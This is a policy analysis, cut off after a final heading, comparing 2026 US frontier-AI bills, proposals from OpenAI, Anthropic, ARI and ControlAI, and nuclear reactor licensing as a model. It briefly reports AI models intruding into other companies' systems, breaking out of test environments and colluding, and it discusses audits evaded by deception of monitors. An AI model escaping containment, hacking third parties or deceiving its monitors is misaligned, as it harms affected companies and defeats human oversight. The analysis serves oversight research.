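The FRONTIER Act's text is dated 22 July, about a week before Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models. That disclosure and the Hugging Face intrusion had more influence on later proposals. In September, Senator Adam Schiff of California cited developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Representative Sara Jacobs, also of California, later pointed to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

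On 16 September a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblower accounts, the coalition asked for binding standards written by government, compulsory independent evaluation before both internal and public deployment, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act of July contained almost no binding government standards, provided only part of the evaluation the coalition wanted, and restricted states' freedom to go further.

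Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a legal duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

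The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one. The senators had published no text by mid-September. A separate bill for an AI Safety Board, with 45 days' access to models, failed to pass in September. The June executive order allows the government at most 30 days of access.

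### Three stronger bills in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under consideration at the start of December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the largest role. Jacobs wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. They published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the release of the draft text to 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or public deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable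 for unintended actions their models took against third parties. This would presumably have let Hugging Face seek damages from OpenAI.

It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with automated AI research. CAISI could require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computation seem more practical, because a limit on capability growth needs a scale that both the company and the regulator trust, and neither could measure the growth before training the model.

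Schiff's MONITOR Act would make it illegal to release a frontier AI model without approval, the strongest of the government powers considered here. Licensed private organisations would do the evaluations. A company can currently decline a review and release its model anyway, so the bill would be a bigger change than Hashim and colleagues suggest when they write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

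Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. It would no longer override state law, but it still has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version, is not a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines the developer | Power to block | State laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
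| S. 5616 | Lapsed in January 2025 | A Commerce Department office | Veto over release | No provision |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | None | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Introduced, no vote | Licensed IVOs | Emergency orders against training, internal use or release | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Published by Trahan | Licensed IVOs | Yes | Stronger laws survive |
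| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Yes, plus emergency orders | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Schiff | Licensed IVOs | No release without approval | Stronger laws survive |

The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it there in September. Bills that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins with Democrats in the majority. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and his administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

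### Whether federal law should replace state law

Supporters of a federal override, including Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the July bill, want companies to follow one uniform standard instead of fifty different ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft's sponsors preferred the term "federalizing".

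*Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives supporters' best answer to critics. State attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules, so the law could be used even if the administration in Washington was passive. The override of state law would also end after three years, which would force Congress to revisit the subject.

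The July bill kept the first safeguard but dropped the second. Its override was narrower, covering only transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but it had no end date. The bill would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", so California could argue that SB 53 is unaffected because its obligations aren't new, although the sponsors' summary names SB 53 as a target.

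A California limit on the computation used for AI research, such as the one proposed in December, appears to fall outside all three subjects. The bill would therefore have removed the mild state rules but might have allowed the strict ones.

Hashim and colleagues call the absence of an override from all three December bills "a remarkable shift". Some caution is sensible, since two of the three have only Democratic sponsors, and in September Senate negotiators from both parties wanted an override. Maloy's support is better evidence of a shift. She says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

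### Money, staff and time

An agency that can block models needs staff who can evaluate them. S. 5616 would have authorised $50 million for its office and let it hire up to 50 staff outside the normal civil-service rules. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, a little under seven times its current budget of $15 million, though Trahan's office called the increase "an order of magnitude". Congress would still have had to appropriate that money separately.

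The July FRONTIER Act authorised no general funding. Companies would have paid fees to cover the cost of the register, but the new under secretary would also have had to write three sets of regulations within 180 days, license IVOs, read their reports and advise on emergency orders.

The sponsors answer that private assessors do most of the work and are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Companies can pay IVOs at market rates, so the government wouldn't need to outbid OpenAI for every evaluator. But someone in government has to know enough to tell a good IVO from a bad one, especially because the July bill shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over disasters involving models they assessed. Their main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence. SAFE's embedded evaluators would reduce the dependence on private judgement, but the government would have to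 recruit many more experts.

Most of SAFE's requirements would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. If the size of training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, the largest run would by then be eight times as big as when the bill passed.

The July FRONTIER Act's timeline isn't much faster. Companies would have a year to publish their plans, and IVO work would begin up to a year after the government licensed the first IVO with the capacity to do it. If no organisation qualified, that work would never be required.

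New regulators need time to hire staff and consult on rules, and a rushed standard could do harm or fail in court. Both bills deal with this delay by making emergency powers available almost immediately, which would help in an obvious crisis. But in the first months, the secretary of commerce would have to recognise an imminent catastrophe without the reports, assessors and standards that might reveal one.

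### Constitutional limits

Companies could challenge these bills under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that the government can require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising. A duty to report stolen model weights would probably survive a challenge under that standard.

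Requiring a company to publish how it judges catastrophic risk is easier to challenge in court, because the company must give opinions on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Congress could lower the legal risk by asking for plans confidentially and limiting what companies must publish to facts, though outside experts would then see less.

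Blocking a release raises the harder question of whether a model is speech. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone hears it. In *Bernstein* (1999), an appeals panel held that the government couldn't require a licence to publish encryption code, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

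The reasoning in *Corley* favours the bills because they address models that help make weapons or break into computers, whatever ideas the models express. A company that sells access to a model also looks more like a product seller than a publisher. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download is closer to the programmer in *Bernstein* and would have a stronger case against the bills.

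If a court treated release as speech, the review procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge and a burden of proof on the censor. S. 5616 allowed 95 days for a first decision and sent appeals to the secretary of commerce. The July FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the secretary, but no court could review a provisional order on ordinary legal grounds during the 45 days it lasts. The bill lets companies challenge the constitutionality of the emergency power itself, and a suspended company may do that first.

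Fines imposed directly by an agency raise a separate constitutional problem. The Supreme Court ruled in *Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose civil penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the accused had a right to a jury trial. Six months later, S. 5616 proposed having an under secretary of commerce fine developers directly. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having the attorney general sue for penalties in court.

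## Designs proposed by AI companies and policy groups

OpenAI, Anthropic and two advocacy groups have each published a design for compulsory review of frontier developers. They disagree about who should conduct the reviews and whether anyone should be able to stop a model.

### OpenAI: evaluation without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order. The paper proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but it would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

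This is a retreat from 2023, when Altman told the Senate that OpenAI supported licensing requirements. OpenAI now argues for "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". That is a good reason to let outsiders test models too, but it does little to justify denying CAISI a veto, since an agency with a veto could still consult them.

The deadline rule has a more practical problem. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the evaluation would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. A company could gain by submitting its model while CAISI's staff were occupied with a competitor's. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of giving the company automatic permission.

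OpenAI proposes that private assessors certified by CAISI periodically review internal models, which an evaluation before public release would miss. The assessors would examine internal use, the security of model weights and progress towards recursive self-improvement. A third party would also audit each year whether the company followed its own plan.

SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants a civilian agency, CAISI, to do this work, whereas the White House chose the NSA. OpenAI proposes that the national security agencies lend CAISI the staff and data it lacks, and that CAISI get access to classified computers.

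### Anthropic: a conditional power to block

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days later, would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would bring in rich laboratories without revenue, which the July FRONTIER Act does not cover.

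Each company would publish a safety plan and, every six months, a report on its overall risks. An independent evaluator would read the full report and publish a review of it, including an opinion on the redactions. The redactions should still let a reader of the public version reach about the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has read the full report.

A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

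- The company did not complete or publish the required documents.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

Anthropic offers lawmakers the option of letting the agency seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. None of these remedies would stop a training run. Anthropic also offers options for restricting the agency, such as making it go to court for each remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk.

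Forbidding the agency to use its own assessment would leave it dependent on the evaluator. Suppose a company rates its model's biological risk as low, the evaluator agrees, and government scientists then find that the model can help a novice make a pathogen. The agency could act only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. The company would also have a reason to play down its risks, because admitting a significant one could lead to a ban. An agency free to act on its own findings would avoid both problems, but it could more easily show favouritism.

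Anthropic would count the theft of model weights as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than California's SB 53. But it would count loss of control only if it caused death or injury. Under that definition, the company probably would not have had to report the intrusions by its own models that it disclosed seven weeks later.

### ARI and ControlAI: a larger role for government

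In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal covering developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for every safety plan, and developers could not revise their plans to expose the public to more risk than earlier versions allowed.

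ARI justifies this partly by asserting that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but it names no models. If the assertion is right, the voluntary reviews work much more like an approval requirement than the public record suggests.

ARI's most original proposal is a confidential quarterly report on the automation of AI research, modelled on the reports that listed American companies file with the securities regulator. A developer would report the share of its computation used by AI systems working autonomously, and how much of their output people check. If staff reviewed 40% of the agents' work in one quarter and 5% in the next, the government would see the fall. The developer would also have to file an extra report within four business days of a material change in automation. It could not be penalised for a truthful disclosure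 alone, so it would have less reason to understate a problem than under Anthropic's design.

In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A court would be involved much sooner than under the July FRONTIER Act, where a provisional order could last 45 days.

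ARI also wants safety plans to include conditions for stopping, a less conspicuous provision that might matter more in practice. Its example is halting development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, but it doesn't specify who can raise a dispute. If an examiner can, an ordinary disagreement could halt a company's work without an emergency order or a judge.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, goes as far as proposing a licensing system. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit a plan for limiting the model's risks, including how to shut it down. Companies building applications on a licensed model would also need licences, with automatic approval for applications similar to existing ones. An independent commission,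 with members from both parties and funding from industry fees, would run the system, and an expert board could order a shutdown.

ControlAI would require a licence for data centres above 10^17 operations a second, or about 320 A100 chips. A centre of that size would take more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 operations, so the requirement would apply to many operators that could not train a covered model in any useful time. With a higher threshold, though, a developer might avoid licensing by combining several smaller centres.

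ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities at any scale, including the ability of AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, this ban would outlaw using one model to write training data for another, a practice common enough that the EU's guidelines count the computation involved. The group's founder, Miotti, now wants similar limits worldwide, as he argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

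Belfield described a slower route to licensing, in which the risk assessments he proposed would eventually develop into a requirement for advance approval, as with rocket launches. Governments could enforce this by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to comply.

| Design | Who it covers | Main reviewer | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developers of the "most capable" models, with no figure | CAISI, plus private assessors | None | Federal law replaces them on frontier safety |
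| Anthropic | Above 10^25 operations, plus a revenue or spending test | Private evaluators, perhaps government later | An agency can block releases, possibly only through a court | They survive unless federal law is at least as strong as this design |
| ARI | At least 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | Government examiners | Emergency orders against development, internal use or release | Stronger laws survive |
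| ControlAI | Above 10^25 operations, plus data centres and applications | Independent commission | No training without a licence | No provision |

### The government examiner

ARI's examiners would work in two kinds of team. One would test models against the federal standards and the thresholds in the company's plan. The other would examine how the company behaves, an approach ARI models on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. A company needs both because the first team can find that a model crossed a threshold and nobody responded, and the second can find that the company never ran a test.

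The examiners would judge whether the company follows its plan and whether the plan meets the federal standards. ARI would eventually let private verifiers help check compliance, but only the government would ever decide whether a plan meets the standards. In addition to scheduled examinations, an incident report or a whistleblower could trigger a special one. Examiners who saw an imminent danger that the standards didn't cover would have to report it immediately, which could lead to an emergency order.

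Khan makes a good practical case for government examiners. Governments usually turn to private assessors when the work is too much for officials, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Officials could start sooner than a new private industry, would not depend on the companies for fees, and would have easier access to the classified information that some tests require.

Hiring is the main difficulty. As Khan notes, the people who know how to evaluate these models have mostly worked at the companies that make them, and special hiring rules don't close the gap between government and company pay. An examiner who hopes to return to OpenAI may examine it less strictly. ARI proposes rotating examiners and restricting their moves to and from the companies they examine, which would reduce that risk but make recruitment harder.

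The examiners' political independence is also a concern after the events of June. An administration that wanted to favour one company could misuse an examiner's permanent access to a competitor's secrets. ControlAI's commission would offer some protection because its members would serve staggered terms. Housing the examiners in the Commerce Department, which ARI suggests as a possibility, would offer less.

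### The licensed private verifier

Private verification grew out of Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which developers pay for oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball developed his own version, and the nonprofit Fathom has promoted the idea to lawmakers. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed organisations compete to check whether companies achieve them. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* presents certification as voluntary, but the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

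The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may seek out lenient ones, a practice it calls "evaluator shopping", and suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high.

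ARI would change the rule as the market grew. At first, government would do every examination. Later, a company would choose one private verifier for each area of risk, and government would examine the same area. In the final phase, the government would assign a second private verifier, which would largely replace its own team. A large disagreement between two examiners would trigger a review. With five developers and ARI's five areas of risk, the final phase would require 50 examinations in each cycle, which is a lot given how few private verifiers exist.

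Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may soften its findings to win the next contract, even if its fee doesn't depend on them. Financial auditors often treat 10% or 15% of their income as the safe limit from one client, but a firm that audits only frontier developers could hardly stay below that. ARI proposes passing all fees through a regulator-run fund and limiting each verifier's income from any one developer.

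The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. That incentive should work for harms an insurer can price and pay for, but less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, since losses beyond its capital wouldn't affect its decisions. Brundage and colleagues also consider insurance more plausible for the risks of using AI systems than for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing them.

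Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would get a company's unredacted risk reports, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to their questions. They could publish their concerns as long as they protected confidential information. Access to a model without safeguards makes an evaluator a target for thieves, so Anthropic wants evaluators' security to match their access. Companies can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on site or on monitored computers.

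Under ARI's design, only the government could revoke an auditor's licence. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate nonprofit to "audit the auditors", similar to the body set up after the Enron scandal to oversee American financial auditors. The nonprofit could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The threat of revocation may be weak in a small market. If only three auditors were qualified, closing one could leave several developers without an auditor.

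Lawsuits could add pressure on verifiers. ARI proposes giving them some protection from liability while government examines the same risks, and withdrawing it once the public depends on their work. This approach seems better than the near-total protection in the July FRONTIER Act.

### How much an audit can establish

"Audit" can mean three weeks of access to a chatbot or years of access to everything a company does. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance to distinguish between such audits, and give rough cost estimates.

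| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What may still escape notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, an overview of its safeguards and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, secret training runs, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Full safety cases, decision records, samples of logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
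| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, the training data, and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing hardware, plus surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At the second, the auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests and check that staff followed the release procedure. At the third, the auditor would look for undisclosed training runs. A fourth-level audit should be reliable even if the company tried hard to cheat, as a treaty between rival countries might require.

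Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, as a near-term goal, the second for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought only the first was achievable. They expected the second to become achievable by the middle of the year, given enough investment, and the others possibly in 2027.

The September commitment requires the six companies to hire auditors by 31 December, but the announced terms do not specify a level on this scale. A company could meet the commitment with a first-level audit of one public model, which would reveal almost nothing about how the company uses other models internally.

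Money shouldn't be the obstacle, as even $5 million a year is small for a company that spends billions. People are scarcer. The paper estimates that only a few hundred work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has an interest in the idea, as he runs a nonprofit that he founded to promote such audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). But the paper acknowledges that cheaper audits would miss some things.

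### Designs that suit the companies

Companies tend to support rules they can already meet. Anthropic and OpenAI both have testing agreements with CAISI, and Anthropic also submits models to the UK's AI Security Institute before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state laws mirroring industry practice passed while stricter ones stalled.

The proposals can still be useful, since a law can bind a company that would otherwise drop a good practice or a competitor that never adopted it. Each company's omissions are more revealing. OpenAI's proposal would give no official a veto, and Anthropic's would give no official a way to stop a training run. Still, Anthropic's proposal would let an agency block Anthropic's own products, which is hard to explain as self-interest alone.

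Some critics accuse large firms of wanting regulation because it burdens smaller rivals more. A $1 million audit would cost 1% of the annual training budget of a company that spends $100 million, but 0.01% for one that spends $10 billion. Neither cost would keep a serious competitor out. Delay could hurt more, because a start-up with one product has nothing else to sell while it waits for a reviewer.

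OpenAI replies that its framework should target the most dangerous systems without "locking today's industry structure into law". Khan answers that nobody can judge this until OpenAI says where the threshold lies and who pays, and that until then the required audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups reaching the frontier. Anthropic replies more concretely that its revenue and spending tests exempt smaller companies, and it wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard, with quick access to a court. The accusation fits ControlAI's licences best, although ControlAI isn't a developer and would restrict large companies most.

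Large companies could gain more from influencing the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measuring recursive self-improvement, using data the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines that benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Officials have to consult the companies, which have most of the expertise, but they can publish the methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decision themselves.

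### Reviewers without tests

Khan's most serious criticism of OpenAI's plan is that much of what it depends on doesn't exist. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and there are few qualified assessors. Even agreeing on definitions takes time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

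If Congress overrode state laws immediately and CAISI needed years to develop its tests, companies would face neither set of rules in the meantime. OpenAI partly anticipates this gap by proposing to add to CAISI's duties gradually and to override state laws only with a "comprehensive federal framework in place". But Congress could enact such a framework long before anyone can run the tests. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a rigorous federal law.

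Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist. Its proposal would still require each developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's passage, while the government paid for new evaluators and built up its own staff. The reviews would be weak at first, though probably better than the companies' own.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of funding CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don’t exist yet". Fathom, which also supports private verification, expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods. The case for a market depends on who picks the verifier. Competition could improve methods if verifiers won business by finding dangers, but when the developer chooses, they may win it by being quick and agreeable.

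ARI has the best answer to the problem of timing. Under its proposal, private verifiers would take over an area of risk only after an official certified, against fixed criteria, that enough of them could do the work. Congress could apply a similar condition to state laws, keeping each in force until the federal government had shown it could run the tests meant to replace it.

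## Nuclear reactor licensing

American companies have needed federal permission to build a nuclear power plant since the 1950s, and further permission to run it. No AI law in force gives officials that much control before a product exists. Reactor licensing is therefore a natural model for people who want AI training to be licensed. Belfield, for example, cites the safety cases required of nuclear plants. Reactor licensing is also a common warning that approval requirements can harm an industry, and Congress and President Trump have been trying to speed it up since 2024.

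### One finding for safety and security

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. *License applications*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires applicants to supply enough information for the regulator to find that the plant will be "in accord with the common defense and security" and give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The regulator can't license a plant that fails either test. The Code also bars it from licensing companies it believes are owned or controlled by foreigners.

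In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit held that the security test did not require the regulator to consider enemy attack. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, had objected in 1967 to two planned reactors in Florida because Cuba might bomb them. The court reasoned that Congress had been concerned about lost or diverted nuclear material, the military's own need for it, and secrets reaching disloyal people. An applicant had to guard against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", while defence against foreign states was the government's job.

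That division of labour would be awkward for AI because developers themselves must withstand foreign intelligence services to meet RAND's top security levels. An AI law that copied the nuclear wording would need to specify who is responsible for that defence.

### Permission to build, then permission to run

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the original two-step route. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the present regulator.

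1. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis, with the design, data on the site, hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them. It also assesses the environmental impact.
2. NRC staff check that the application is complete, hold a public meeting near the site, and review everything from earthquake risk to emergency plans.
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, reviews the application and reports to the NRC's five commissioners.
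4. After a compulsory public hearing, the NRC can issue a construction permit.
5. The company later submits a final safety analysis, covering the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures. Staff and the committee review it, and people whom the plant might affect can request another hearing.
6. The NRC can then issue an operating licence.

A company can't prove that a nuclear plant is safe before it has finished designing it. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), a dispute over a new type of reactor about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The regulator had issued a construction permit in 1956 without a public hearing, although its advisory committee was "at best noncommittal" about safety. Three unions challenged the permit and lost. The Court ruled that a construction permit required only reasonable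 assurance that a reactor of the general type could run safely at the site, and that the regulator could leave the definitive safety finding until it considered the operating licence.

By then, though, the company has spent most of its money, and officials are under pressure to approve the reactor. The Detroit reactor got its licence and partly melted in October 1966, when a metal plate added late in the project for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. Congress had strengthened the early review in 1957 by making the advisory committee's review compulsory and its reports public, except for classified material.

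In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which moves most of the argument to before construction. The company submits about as much detail as an operating licence requires, and gets permission to build the plant and conditional permission to run it. The licence lists tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC also certifies designs for 15 years at a time, and when a company uses a certified design, objectors can't reopen the questions settled in the certification. This protects investors from a late refusal, but the company has to complete its design early and keep to it. According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98% of operating American plants took the two-step route.

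Outright refusals are rare. In 1984 a licensing board denied an operating licence to the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois over poor quality control, then approved it that October after more hearings. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the start-up Oklo, which hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC can also revoke a licence and, in cases of extreme importance, enter a plant and operate it.

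### Guards, mock attacks and resident inspectors

The applicant's security plan is separate and confidential. It covers guards, barriers, staff vetting and the response to an attack. The plan must work against a "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers, including insiders, that a plant should be able to defeat. The NRC makes only the outline of that threat public. If a licensing hearing involves protected information, the U.S. Code requires parallel procedures that keep it secret with "minimum impairment" of the parties' rights.

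Each plant also undergoes a mock attack at least every three years. A team using laser equipment instead of live ammunition tries to reach the machinery that keeps the reactor safe, while the plant's guards try to stop them and NRC inspectors watch. In the 1990s, such exercises exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested, all of which had approved security plans.

The choice of attackers matters too. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, a security company that also guarded about half the plants, to supply them. AI developers that choose their own auditors create a similar conflict of interest. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied nuclear security among other regimes. Under one of their designs for AI, officials would approve each developer's security plan and government hackers would try to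 break in.

NRC inspectors work full-time at every plant, normally at least two per site. They watch the control room, check maintenance and read the company's records of faults. The NRC has traditionally moved them to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the staff. Inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the company postpone the inspection that revealed the damage.

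### Separating the promoter from the regulator

The first regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, also had the job of promoting nuclear power, and the same conflict of roles later arose in offshore oil. Hearings on emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s revealed that some of the commission's experts doubted its safety claims. Critics argued that the commission was too committed to the industry to regulate it properly. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

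This history is a reason against putting the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, as many of the AI bills would. Promoting American business is central to the department's mission, and an official who blocked a leading company's model would be working against that mission.

### What paper review missed at Three Mile Island

Having a separate regulator did not prevent a serious accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in February 1978, and about half its core melted on 28 March 1979.

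A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators assumed it was shut because a light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but the light did not show whether it had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

The licensing reviews had concentrated on dramatic accidents, especially the sudden break of a large pipe, and had paid much less attention to small leaks, confusing control-room instruments and what operators would do under stress. President Jimmy Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the fundamental problems lay more with people and organisations than with equipment. A similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island.

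Afterwards the NRC expanded its new resident inspector programme and tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. Reviewers of AI safety plans could easily repeat the original error if they focus on spectacular misuse, such as a novice making a pathogen, and give less attention to how staff supervise internal models, even though the Hugging Face intrusion began with such models.

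### The time and money a licence takes

The table covers the first new reactors to start up under a combined licence, and the first small modular reactor that the NRC certified.

| | Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | NuScale's small reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Application | March 2008 | December 2016 |
| Decision | Licence in February 2012 | Staff safety approval in August 2020, certification in January 2023 |
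| Time | Almost four years | Under four years to staff approval, six to certification |
| Money | Project estimate of $14 billion, which more than doubled | More than $500 million to prepare the application, by NuScale's account |
| Result | Both units in operation by 2024 | First planned plant cancelled in 2023 |

*New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, gives the cost estimate for Vogtle and the amount it rose. Even if the licence had cost $200 million, a deliberately high guess, that would be less than 1% of a $28 billion project.

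A licence can also add costs after a company receives it. In 2012 inspectors found that the steel reinforcement for a foundation at the Vogtle plant didn't match the licensed design, and the company needed a licence amendment before it could pour the concrete. Delay is especially expensive at that stage because the company has already spent so much. If it borrows at 8%, a year's delay costs $40 million in interest when it has spent $500 million, and $800 million when it has spent $10 billion.

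Regulation accounts for only part of the $500 million NuScale spent, because any careful company would have needed some of the same engineering. The total was still a huge sum for a company with no product to sell. NuScale then raised the planned output of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts and had to seek another approval, which the NRC granted in May 2025. By then, its first customer had cancelled because the plant's expected cost had risen steeply.

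### Faster reviews since 2024

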